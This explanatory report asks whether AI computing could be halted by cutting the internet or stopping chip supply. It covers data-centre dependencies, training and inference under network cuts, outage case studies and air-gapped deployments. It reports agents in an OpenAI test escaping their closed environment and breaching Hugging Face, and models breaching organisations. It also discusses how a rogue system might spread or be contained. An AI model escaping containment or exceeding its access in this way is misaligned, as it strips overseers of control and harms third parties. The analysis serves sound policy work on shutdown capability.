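# Could AI computing be halted by cutting the internet or stopping the supply of chips?

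## What AI data centres depend on, and what a halt would mean

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that most users reach over the internet. Two proposals for stopping AI in an emergency are to shut down the internet, or enough of it to cut these data centres off, and to stop making the specialised processors that AI runs on. The effect of either would depend on which physical inputs data centres need and how quickly computing would stop without them.

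### From a typed question to a chip

When someone at home types a question into a chatbot, their computer gets the chatbot's numerical address from the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that matches names such as example.org to these addresses. The question then goes to their internet service provider (ISP), a company that connects homes, firms and data centres to the internet. Few ISPs reach everywhere themselves, so they hand traffic to other networks at internet exchange points (IXPs), buildings where many networks connect, or pay the owner of a backbone, a long-distance, high-capacity network between cities and countries, to carry it. Tens of thousands of independent networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, using a common set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network picks from the routes its neighbours offer, so nobody plans the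 whole route centrally. If one path disappears, the announcements change and traffic takes another path if one exists.

The largest cloud companies carry the question for much of this journey on private networks. They own or lease long-distance fibre between their data centres, known as a private backbone, and extend it to exchange points near their customers. The question may therefore move from the public internet to the backbone within the user's city. The backbone is a separate network from the public internet, but its fibre often lies in the same trenches and undersea cables.

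At the data centre, ordinary servers decrypt the question, check the user's account and pass the question to machines with spare capacity. Those machines hold the AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so several chips each hold part of it and exchange intermediate results for every piece of the answer. They do this over short, very fast links inside the building, without using the internet. The data centre sends the answer back to the user piece by piece as the chips produce it.

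Engineers use a separate route, the control plane, to start jobs or add machines. This is the cloud software that starts, stops and manages machines. It is distinct from the work running on them, and either can fail without the other. Some customers, including militaries and intelligence services, want no outside access by any route, so they buy air-gapped installations, which suppliers build to run with no connection to the public internet.

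### Training, inference and what the building needs

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that produces or improves those weights. The chips process a batch of text or other data, calculate how far off the model's predictions are, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. This usually takes weeks or months on many linked chips. The chips have to combine their corrections at each step before starting the next, so training needs very fast links between them. Operators also save the weights at intervals, so that they lose only hours of work in a crash, not the whole run. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions, as with the question above.

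Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, point out that serving a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it. The model's weights are also easy to move. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit line can carry in about thirteen minutes. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model.

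For either kind of work, a data centre needs a constant supply of electricity. If the grid fails, batteries typically cover the first minutes, and then generators take over until their fuel runs out. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cooling is nearly as urgent, because the chips turn almost all of that electricity into heat and slow down or switch off if they get too hot. A data centre also needs some staff around the clock to keep the equipment running and replace failed parts.

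Data centres receive other supplies, including new chips, software updates and spare parts, only occasionally. A data centre that misses a delivery keeps running, though with somewhat fewer working machines over time. A public chatbot needs a network connection at all times, but a training run whose data is already in the building might not. The case for cutting the internet depends heavily on whether such a run can continue without a connection.

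### The calls for a kill switch

Events involving AI agents gave these questions some urgency in the summer of 2026. Agents are models connected to tools so that they can browse, run code or send email over many steps with little human supervision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that the model only emits a request, which a separate, conventional program carries out. Revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connection stops the agent from acting, whatever the model goes on producing.

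In July OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, how well its models could break into computer systems. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and got out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. The breach ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until the 19th, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Later in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

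Demands for a "kill switch" followed. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, uses the term for both an emergency shutdown under human control and a control that revokes an AI's access to the internet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested mandatory kill switches in September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and California's governor told a panel of experts to study the idea, according to The Indian Express (2026). Bills in Congress would require something similar, but by December lawmakers had no clear consensus on which AI measures could become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That same week, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Bill Gates thinks the kill-switch debate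 is misconceived. In remarks that Giella quotes, he said AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and defy shutdown, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring.

Most of the kill-switch proposals concern one system with a known owner. Colgan and colleagues put the options for such a case in order. First, somebody detects the problem. The developer or cloud provider then disconnects the system or revokes its credentials, the developer shuts down the model, and the data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The last two steps are compelling the surrounding network companies to cut the connection and then cutting the electricity supply. Stopping AI computing everywhere would be much harder. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one "an almost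 impossible thing to do".

### Four meanings of "halt"

People who want AI halted may want any of four things, and a measure that achieves one may not achieve the others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar division. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to build the capacity for a halt. The paper distinguishes limits on training, inference and post-training (further training of a model that already works), and treats the spread of models as a separate problem. When considering network cuts, it helps to divide inference further by who is using the model.

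Stopping training would prevent new or improved models, but the models that developers have already trained would remain. Barnett and colleagues therefore accept that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to concentrate on inference, and measures aimed at training matter less.

Stopping public use means customers lose access. The US government did this in June 2026, apparently without intending to go so far, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July. As Perez describes it, the directive covered access to two finished models, not the training of others. Anthropic also still had the weights, so it could restore the models within three weeks.

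AI companies can keep using their models internally when the public service is off. Their staff and automated systems run models, including unreleased ones, to write code, do research and carry out tests. The agents in the Hugging Face breach ran mainly on an internal research prototype, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as covering systems that companies offer to third parties and excluding incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to that breach. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees part of the danger in internal use. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the escaped agents.

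The last meaning is stopping a model from being copied elsewhere, whether by a thief, an employee or the AI system itself. It is too late to do this for models whose developers have published the weights. For the rest, the difficulty depends on how far the copies have spread. Barnett and colleagues judge that a system confined to data centres is technically fairly simple to shut down, but they are unsure that any method would work on one that has spread across personal computers.

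Cutting networks could also stop an AI from copying itself while computers keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes the aftermath of a disaster in which power returns but networks, down to consumer devices, stay disconnected. This might keep a rogue system contained even with electricity available to run it. According to the paper, probably no one would accept such a disconnection unless the damage had already come close to threatening human existence.

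### The argument in six premises

In September 2026, Rosenfeld, a private individual, proposed mechanical breakers that would cut power to the internet "and by extension AI" in a post titled *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*. Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, used a global internet shutdown as an example of something nearly impossible when he discussed a universal AI kill switch in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, asking, "Can we shut down the internet globally?" The proposal to stop the supply of chips is more developed. Barnett and colleagues call it a chip production moratorium, an agreed or imposed stop to the manufacture of new AI chips.

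Put together, the case for halting AI by these means has six premises.

1. Disconnected compute stops. Most advanced AI runs on cloud compute, meaning AI chips in large data centres that users or developers reach over a network, and those chips cease to do AI work when the connection goes.
2. The internet can be cut thoroughly enough. Engineers could take down the backbones, ISPs and exchange points, and the private backbones too if need be, so that no route remains that matters.
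3. Governments can make operators cut it. They could order an internet shutdown, a deliberate interruption of access across a region or country, and enforce it through instruments such as the telecom licence, the permit that a company needs to run a communications network.
4. Enough governments would act at once. Data centres and the routes between them lie in many countries, and computing that stops in one could continue in another.
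5. AI chips come from few enough places to stop them. Somewhere in the supply chain there is a chokepoint, a stage with so few operators that controlling them controls the whole.
6. Stopping new chips halts AI. The installed stock, all the AI chips already made and in use, would not be enough to carry on with, or would not last.

The plan to cut the internet needs all of the first four premises. The last two belong to the chip plan, which could succeed even if cutting the internet is hopeless. Whether the chip plan also needs the fourth is debatable, since Barnett and colleagues say that one state might, as a last resort, impose a production stop alone. The premises also change with the kind of halt. "Disconnected compute stops" is a different claim about a public chatbot than about a training run, and the sixth premise looks different to someone who wants to prevent larger future models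 than to someone worried about an existing one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly breaks down the everyday "just switch it off" argument. That argument works if people can recognise the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Cutting whole networks makes tracing much less necessary, since nobody has to know which machines run the dangerous system if all of them stop. But it requires more reach, legal power and international agreement than unplugging one cable does. The risk of creating a greater hazard also remains, because hospitals and banks use the same internet as the data centres. The six premises concern only whether a halt could be achieved, not whether it would be worth the damage.

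## Whether cutting the network would stop AI training

A training run in a single data centre communicates almost entirely inside the building. If the public internet were cut, the run would probably continue for days, and with a few engineers on site it might continue for weeks. When a large company spreads a run over several sites, it connects them with private fibre, which a cut to the public internet would not affect. The cut would stop runs that small firms and volunteers carry out together over ordinary internet connections, but those have used about a thousandth of the computing that goes into the largest models.

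### One training step on one site

Before a training run starts, the developer converts its text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and copies them to storage at the site. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a figure of 14.8 trillion tokens for the training data of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. At four bytes each, these take up about 59 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. Images and video need far more space, but Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin has exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes) in a building beside the chips.

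At each step, servers read a batch of tokens from this storage and divide it among groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. Each group tries to predict its tokens and uses its errors to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how a small change to that weight would alter the error. The groups exchange and average their gradients, then adjust their weights in the same way, so every copy stays identical.

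This exchange is why the building has very fast internal links, but none of the traffic needs to leave the site. Chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of its newest AI data centres, describes links of 800 gigabits per second between chips and says the company built on two storeys partly to shorten the cables. A single slow or broken chip can hold up all the others, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

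Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that operators save at intervals, also go to storage on the site. Some operators send a second copy to another site in case of fire or flood. They would lose that protection if the network were cut, but could still restart from the local copy.

### What the run needs from outside

Engineers usually monitor a training run remotely. If they lose their connection, the computation continues until a fault occurs that needs their attention. Hardware failures are constant in large runs, but software has to handle most of them automatically. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulate a deliberately harsh case in which each chip fails once a year on average. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that means a failure about every five minutes (one year divided by 100,000). Even if the true rate is ten times lower, a run that needed people to fix most failures would make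 little progress. People are still needed to deal with unusual faults, such as a sudden rise in the model's error, and to replace hardware once the spare machines run out. The technicians who replace hardware already work on site, and engineers can travel there.

Software downloads matter less, because the machines load their programs at the start and keep them in memory. A restart could fail, however, if the start-up procedure tries to fetch a package from a public website. A company that doesn't keep its own copies of everything could therefore lose its training run at the first serious fault after the cut.

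Logins between machines in a data centre may fail sooner, because many rely on digital credentials that expire within hours or days. A separate service issues replacements. If that service runs on site, it can keep doing so after the network is cut. If it runs elsewhere, machines will begin to reject one another's requests as the old credentials expire. How long a particular training run would last therefore depends on choices its operator made beforehand, and developers do not appear to have published tests of a large run disconnected from the outside network.

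### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, comes fairly close to such a test. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault hit its data centres in Northern Virginia, a region it calls US-EAST-1. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Two copies of a program were updating the database's DNS records. One was running late and overwrote the current records with old ones, which the other then deleted as out of date. This left the database's name with no address, and new connections to it failed for nearly three hours.

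AWS reports that machines customers had already started stayed healthy throughout, but that customers could not start new ones. Its management software holds a kind of lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that relied on the database. As those checks failed, the leases ran out. Work already running on a server continued, but AWS could not start anything new there. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it could finish, and engineers had to restart parts of it. Launches did not return fully to normal until 14 hours after the first fault.

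The outage looked much worse from outside. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down. A training run should cope better with a frozen control plane than a popular app, because it keeps the same machines for weeks and they communicate mostly with each other. A popular app calls many cloud services for every click and constantly adds and removes machines.

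The outage caused two problems that could also stop a disconnected training run, even if its chips still worked. Some clusters of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not renew their credentials. An automatic process tried to replace their machines, but new machines were failing to launch, so the clusters remained unusable. AWS restored the last of them more than a day after the outage began. Elsewhere, automatic health checks wrongly marked working machines as faulty and took them out of service.

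The outage is limited evidence about an internet cut, because the cables and routes were all working, the fault lasted hours, and AWS does not discuss training jobs. It shows that computing can continue after the software that manages it fails, at least for most of a day. A real cut would also keep remote engineers out, whereas in October Amazon's staff could log in and make repairs. But a site built for training can keep its management software in the same building, where it would still be reachable during a cut.

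### Training that uses live websites

Someone might object that this describes an older kind of training. Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Some of those tasks involve searching the web or operating other companies' software, which the model could not practise without the internet.

That is true of some tasks. Each task comes with an environment, the software that presents it, carries out the model's actions and scores the result. Many environments can run entirely inside the data centre:

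- mathematics problems with known answers
- programming tasks, where the model's code runs on an isolated machine against prepared tests
- games and simulators
- copies of websites and office software that the developer hosts itself
- written answers that another model on the same site grades

Other tasks need a connection, most clearly those that use live web search. So do tasks on real websites, tasks that call another company's service, and tasks graded by people who work elsewhere. A programming task may or may not need one, depending on whether the packages it uses are already on the machine or have to be downloaded from a public repository partway through.

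Developers seldom disclose the proportions, but they have reasons to prefer local environments. Live websites change between attempts, limit requests, and can be damaged by an agent. OpenAI's July test, for example, used an environment that was meant to be closed, and its agents had to break out of it to reach the open internet.

The effect of a live tool failing depends on how the training uses scores. In the common method that Epoch AI describes, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If the search tool is down for the whole group, every attempt fails equally and the model learns nothing. The training software for INTELLECT-2, a model that more than 800 scattered machines helped to train, discarded such groups anyway. So a complete failure mostly wastes computing. A partial failure is worse,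 because attempts that happened not to use the broken tool score better and the model learns to avoid it. In either case, engineers can remove the affected tasks and continue with the rest. Cutting the network would badly hurt the training of web-research agents, but it would not affect most training on mathematics and code. Nor would it affect pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns from stored text.

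### Training across several sites

Microsoft says large training jobs are fast exceeding the power and space available at one facility. In November 2025 it opened a data centre called Fairwater near Atlanta and linked it to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The Wisconsin site became fully operational in June 2026, as w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reported.

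Microsoft uses a private network to link AI data centres. The company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fibre-optic cables that carry data between sites without congestion. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds that Microsoft built the network for AI work and does not share it with general cloud traffic. *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes, quotes a Microsoft executive who put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. The notes also report that Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and that OpenAI has confirmed doing something similar for GPT-4.5.

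Training needs such links because the copies of a model exchange so much data. A model with 1 trillion parameters (also called weights), at 2 bytes each, exchanges about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, every time its copies synchronise. A conventional run synchronises at every update, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates. The table counts a single transfer in one direction and ignores the time spent on the training itself.

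| Speed of the link | One synchronisation | 235,000 synchronisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 10 hours |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 44 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 119 years |

A gigabit is the speed of a fast home or office connection, and 119 years is too long to wait, so conventional training across sites is only practical on something like Microsoft's private network. Shutting down ISPs and exchange points would not stop that network, unless its equipment depends on them in a way Microsoft has not described.

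Cutting the private fibre as well would stall a conventional training run at its next synchronisation, but would not necessarily end it. In Google's arrangement, each group of 4,096 chips held a complete copy of the model, so the operator could reload the last checkpoint at any one site and continue with fewer chips.

A single site may be enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Wisconsin has computing power equal to 446,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that OpenAI probably trains models there. If the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, as Epoch AI assumes for Atlanta, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. In December 2025 Epoch AI considered 3 × 10²⁷ enough for a frontier training run. The frontier has moved since then, but Epoch AI also expects the site to grow about tenfold by mid-2028. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve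 AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Synchronising less often

Researchers have also found ways for the copies to exchange less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which a team led by Arthur Douillard published in 2023. Each site trains a copy of the model alone for many steps, on its own share of the data, before the sites compare results.

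Suppose there are M sites, the shared weights are θ, and after H steps alone site m has arrived at θₘ. The sites compute the average change,

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)],

and treat Δ as though it were an ordinary gradient. In the simplest version they subtract it from θ, which amounts to averaging the copies. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average change is 0.08 and the new shared value is 0.92. DiLoCo does better than this by adding momentum, so that changes which keep pointing the same way build up speed.

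Epoch AI reports that H can go as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality, which would reduce the 119 years in the table to about 87 days. Later versions also shrink each exchange, by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes, and they send the model in pieces while training continues. But going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a conventional run for the same result.

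Google has the most advanced published version. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

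In decoupled training, each site trains without waiting for the others, and a central program collects changes from whichever sites respond. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, and their system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Conventional training managed 27%, or 58% if it could shrink to work around broken chips. Google's announcement shows only the 27% figure. The system would handle a site that lost its connection like any other failure, and the remaining sites would keep training. The isolated site could also keep training on its own data, though its copy of the model would gradually drift away from theirs. Because the experiments concern broken hardware, they don't show how many days the copies could drift apart before merging them did more harm than good.

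Methods like this let a training run survive the loss of a link, which makes a cut less effective. But they also let companies use public connections where they used to need private fibre, and an internet shutdown could disrupt training at a company that did so.

### Training over the public internet

For now, the people who train AI over public connections are mostly outside the large companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance implications, distinguishes between a cloud giant training across its own scattered data centres and a community training over the internet. Only the community's training depends on the networks a shutdown would target.

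The largest model trained over the public internet so far is probably Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run as the biggest collaborative one of its kind. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, but it was trained over a 1-gigabit network between clusters, which may not have been the public internet. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days.

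Covenant-72B shows how such a run depends on the internet. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, it trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising with the others. To synchronise, it uploaded a compressed file of changes to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company. A checking program, coordinated through a blockchain called Bittensor, chose up to 20 contributions, and every participant downloaded them. The training data also arrived over the internet, a portion at a time. In a complete shutdown, each participant could finish its 20 minutes of training but could not synchronise. It could continue alone, but even if its data lasted, the run would take roughly 17 times as long, because about 17 participants contributed to a typical round. A shutdown would disrupt the Pluralis run more, because its contributors split the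 model between them and no single machine had all of it.

At least 70 participants came and went during the Covenant run, and new ones replaced those who left. Cutting off only one country would have removed the participants there and slowed the rest for a while. Blocking the storage or the blockchain would have done more damage with less effort, at least until the organisers moved to a different provider.

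The result is well behind the frontier. Covenant-72B scores about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which Fairwater Wisconsin could do in half an hour. The computing power used for this kind of training has been growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times for the largest runs. Epoch AI calculates that the two would meet in about five and a half years if both rates held. It doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips from people who have other uses for them, and it does not expect the two to meet this decade.

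## Whether cutting the network would stop AI models from being used

A thorough internet cut would stop most people from using AI models within seconds, because the models run in distant data centres and their answers travel over the network. The chips would still work, though, and anyone who could reach them by another route could keep using them. Developers' own staff and agents often have such a route. Some governments and companies keep models on closed networks, and people who have downloaded a model to their own computer can run it without a connection.

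### Where a cut stops a question

A training run may have months of data stored on site, but a chatbot's chips sit idle until a question arrives. The question and its answer must both cross every network between the user and the data centre. Some AI companies also route their web traffic through an intermediary such as Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and passes on the rest.

Wherever the connection breaks, the user's question doesn't reach the chips, which process other users' requests or sit idle. If it breaks in the middle of an answer, the text stops on the user's screen, and the chips may finish generating the answer or stop. The user loses little in either case, because inference doesn't change the weights, so the user can ask again when the connection returns.

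A user's question can also go unanswered when every cable is working. The user's device needs DNS to find the service, and the service needs to check who the user is. If DNS or the identity check goes down, the chips have no questions to process.

Cutting the network would therefore more or less stop a public chatbot, in the sense that its chips would sit idle, but it would not stop any model whose users are on the same side of the cut as its chips.

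### Five kinds of use and three kinds of cut

The public reaches AI models through consumer internet providers, at home or on a phone. Large firms can avoid the public internet by leasing a private line from their offices into a cloud company's network, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell such connections. An AI developer's staff and agents work inside the company's own network, where the model, the code they work on and the programs that carry out an agent's actions may all be in the same few buildings. Air-gapped installations serve users on a closed network. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

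The narrowest of the three cuts in the table affects only consumer ISPs. Cutting the public backbone also takes down the exchange points but leaves private backbones intact. The last cut severs every cable out of the data centre, including private fibre.

| Who uses the model | Consumer ISPs cut | Public backbone cut | Every outside link of the data centre cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Stops at home and on phones | Stops for most people; may continue where an ISP connects directly to the cloud company nearby | Stops |
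| Firms with private lines into a cloud | Continues in the office; stops for staff at home | Continues if the private line stays up | Stops |
| The developer's staff and agents | Stops for staff at home; offices and agents continue | Continues over the private backbone; agents lose most of the web | Stops for staff elsewhere; agents and staff in the building continue |
| Air-gapped installations | Continues | Continues on site; may stop for users at other sites | Continues on site; stops for users at other sites |
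| Open-weight models on local machines | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Some of these cells depend on local details. A firm's private line often uses a backbone operator's fibre. The line would keep working if the operator only stopped carrying public traffic, but probably not if it switched off its equipment. An air-gapped network can also cover many sites, as military ones do, and the lines between them may run through the same trenches as other cables. If a country keeps a domestic network running during a shutdown, its residents could still use a chatbot hosted within the country.

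People who fear a dangerous AI system would care most about its use by the developer's own staff and agents. If every outside link were cut, an agent that writes code and tests it on machines in the same building could keep working, but it could not act on anything outside. If OpenAI had cut its outside links during the July breach, the attack on Hugging Face would have ended, but the agents could have kept running. Cutting the links would therefore satisfy someone worried about attacks on other people's computers, but not someone who wants to stop AI systems from doing AI research.

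Cutting the network is a crude way to control an AI agent, but many organisations have no better method ready. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

### How little capacity text needs

The table treats each cut as complete. A real shutdown may leave some capacity, and text needs remarkably little. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at the same moment, each at 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A token of English text takes up about 5 bytes, so the total is

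1,000,000 users × 50 tokens × 5 bytes = 250 million bytes a second,

or 2 gigabits a second, since a byte is 8 bits. About 400 people watching high-definition video at 5 megabits a second use as much. Each text user needs only 2 kilobits a second, and an old dial-up modem could carry more than twenty of them.

The figure of 2 gigabits a second is a minimum, because services usually send each token as soon as it is ready, along with addresses and formatting that take up far more space than the token. At 200 bytes a token, a million users would need 80 gigabits a second, which is still only one five-thousandth of the capacity claimed for Microsoft's private AI network. Operators could remove most of this increase by sending the text in larger pieces.

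Other uses need more data than text chat. A coding agent might send 100,000 tokens of code and notes with each request, or about half a megabyte. A million agents doing that once a minute would upload about 67 gigabits a second. Pictures, voice and video need even more. Opening a chatbot's web page can take more data than an hour of its answers, which total about 0.9 megabytes.

A shutdown that removed 99% of a country's network capacity could still leave enough for people to use AI models by text. However, all other traffic would compete for the remaining 1%, and connections on badly congested links tend to time out, so AI traffic would probably need priority from the network operators or a link of its own. Even so, a government that wanted to stop text use by reducing capacity would have to come very close to removing all of it.

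Reducing network capacity would do much more to prevent a model from being copied than to prevent it from being used. A one-terabyte file of model weights would take about three months to move over a link of 1 megabit a second, while the same link could carry answers to 500 text users. A government that mainly feared the theft or escape of a model could therefore get much of what it wanted by severely limiting outgoing data, without stopping anyone from asking questions.

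### Facebook's disconnected data centres

On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally cut off all its own data centres. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess spare capacity on the company's private backbone. According to Facebook (2021), the command took down every connection in the backbone, and a bug stopped an auditing tool from blocking it. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* reported that the outage lasted almost six hours.

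Facebook serves its users from large data centres, much as a chatbot company does. Small facilities closer to the users pass requests on to these data centres and answer DNS queries for Facebook's addresses. When the facilities lost contact with the data centres, they treated this as a sign that their own connections were faulty and withdrew the BGP announcements that other networks used to reach them. The DNS servers were still working, but queries could no longer get to them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables".

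The machines stayed on, but individual data centres reported that their power use had dropped by tens of megawatts, and Facebook's engineers worried about what would happen if it jumped back all at once. Facebook does not say why it dropped, but the most likely explanation is that servers with no requests to answer had gone idle. The power use of AI chips would probably drop too, since they use much less when waiting than when working. Facebook restored its services gradually, following procedures it had practised in drills, and had no further large failures.

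This is good evidence that disconnecting a data centre can stop a public service while leaving the equipment ready to resume. It is weaker evidence about computing jobs that need no users, because Facebook did not report what happened to any of them.

The outage also shows that a company's own staff can lose access. Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through either their normal connection or the separate emergency one, and the loss of DNS broke many of their internal tools. The company had to send people to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down. If an AI developer's internal tools depend on outside services, its staff might be unable to use its models, even from the office, though a developer that expected a cut could prepare for it.

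### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Four years later, a much smaller fault at Cloudflare made two of the best-known chatbots hard to reach while their chips were still working. Cloudflare handles traffic for about 20% of the world's websites. A visitor's request goes first to Cloudflare, which scores how likely it is to come from a bot, applies the site owner's rules, and fetches the page from the owner's servers if it needs to.

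On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of the file used to produce those scores. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. According to Cloudflare (2025), visitors began seeing error pages at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) confirmed from outside Cloudflare that the errors came from its processing of requests, not from lost connections. The cables, routes and customers' own machines were still working.

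News reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), listed ChatGPT, OpenAI's video service Sora, and Anthropic's Claude among the affected services. The companies' own notices describe a narrower outage. OpenAI (2025) wrote that for about three hours some users got errors on its websites, including the web version of ChatGPT and Sora.com. Its phone apps and its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, were unaffected. OpenAI blamed an outside networking provider without naming it. Anthropic's notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), lists only the website claude.ai as affected. Anthropic also blamed an outside vendor.

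Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a similar outage on 5 December, when 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records an outage of about half an hour that same morning, which ended after an unnamed "upstream provider" fixed a fault.

Public access to an AI model is therefore easier to disrupt than the model itself. One company's faulty file interrupted access to OpenAI's service for people using a web browser. But there was more than one route to the service, and people using the phone app may not have noticed anything. A government that blocked only the most visible route would get a similar result, and the developer could move its website to another provider. By contrast, the AWS outage a month earlier came from a problem inside the cloud company's own systems, so using a different route would not have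 helped.

### Models built to run without a connection

Several large suppliers now sell AI systems that run permanently without an internet connection, so cutting the internet would not stop them. Google made its Gemini models generally available on air-gapped equipment in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google supplies the hardware, and customers operate it in their own buildings. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the system as disconnected from both the public internet and Google's own cloud, and available as full data-centre racks or a rugged portable unit. In India, the telecom company Airtel sells a version to defence and government customers, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*.

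Microsoft announced something similar in February 2026. The main technical difference between the connected and disconnected versions is where the control plane runs, according to Phillips (2026) in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*. In the connected version, it runs in Microsoft's cloud and manages the customer's machines from there. The disconnected version keeps it on the customer's own hardware, along with the user accounts and security rules, so the customer can start, stop and manage models without contacting Microsoft.

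An "on-premises" system is not necessarily "air-gapped". In December 2026 AWS began to offer Anthropic and OpenAI models inside customers' own data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The purpose is to let organisations use the models without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Such a system might still rely on a control plane somewhere else and gradually fail without it.

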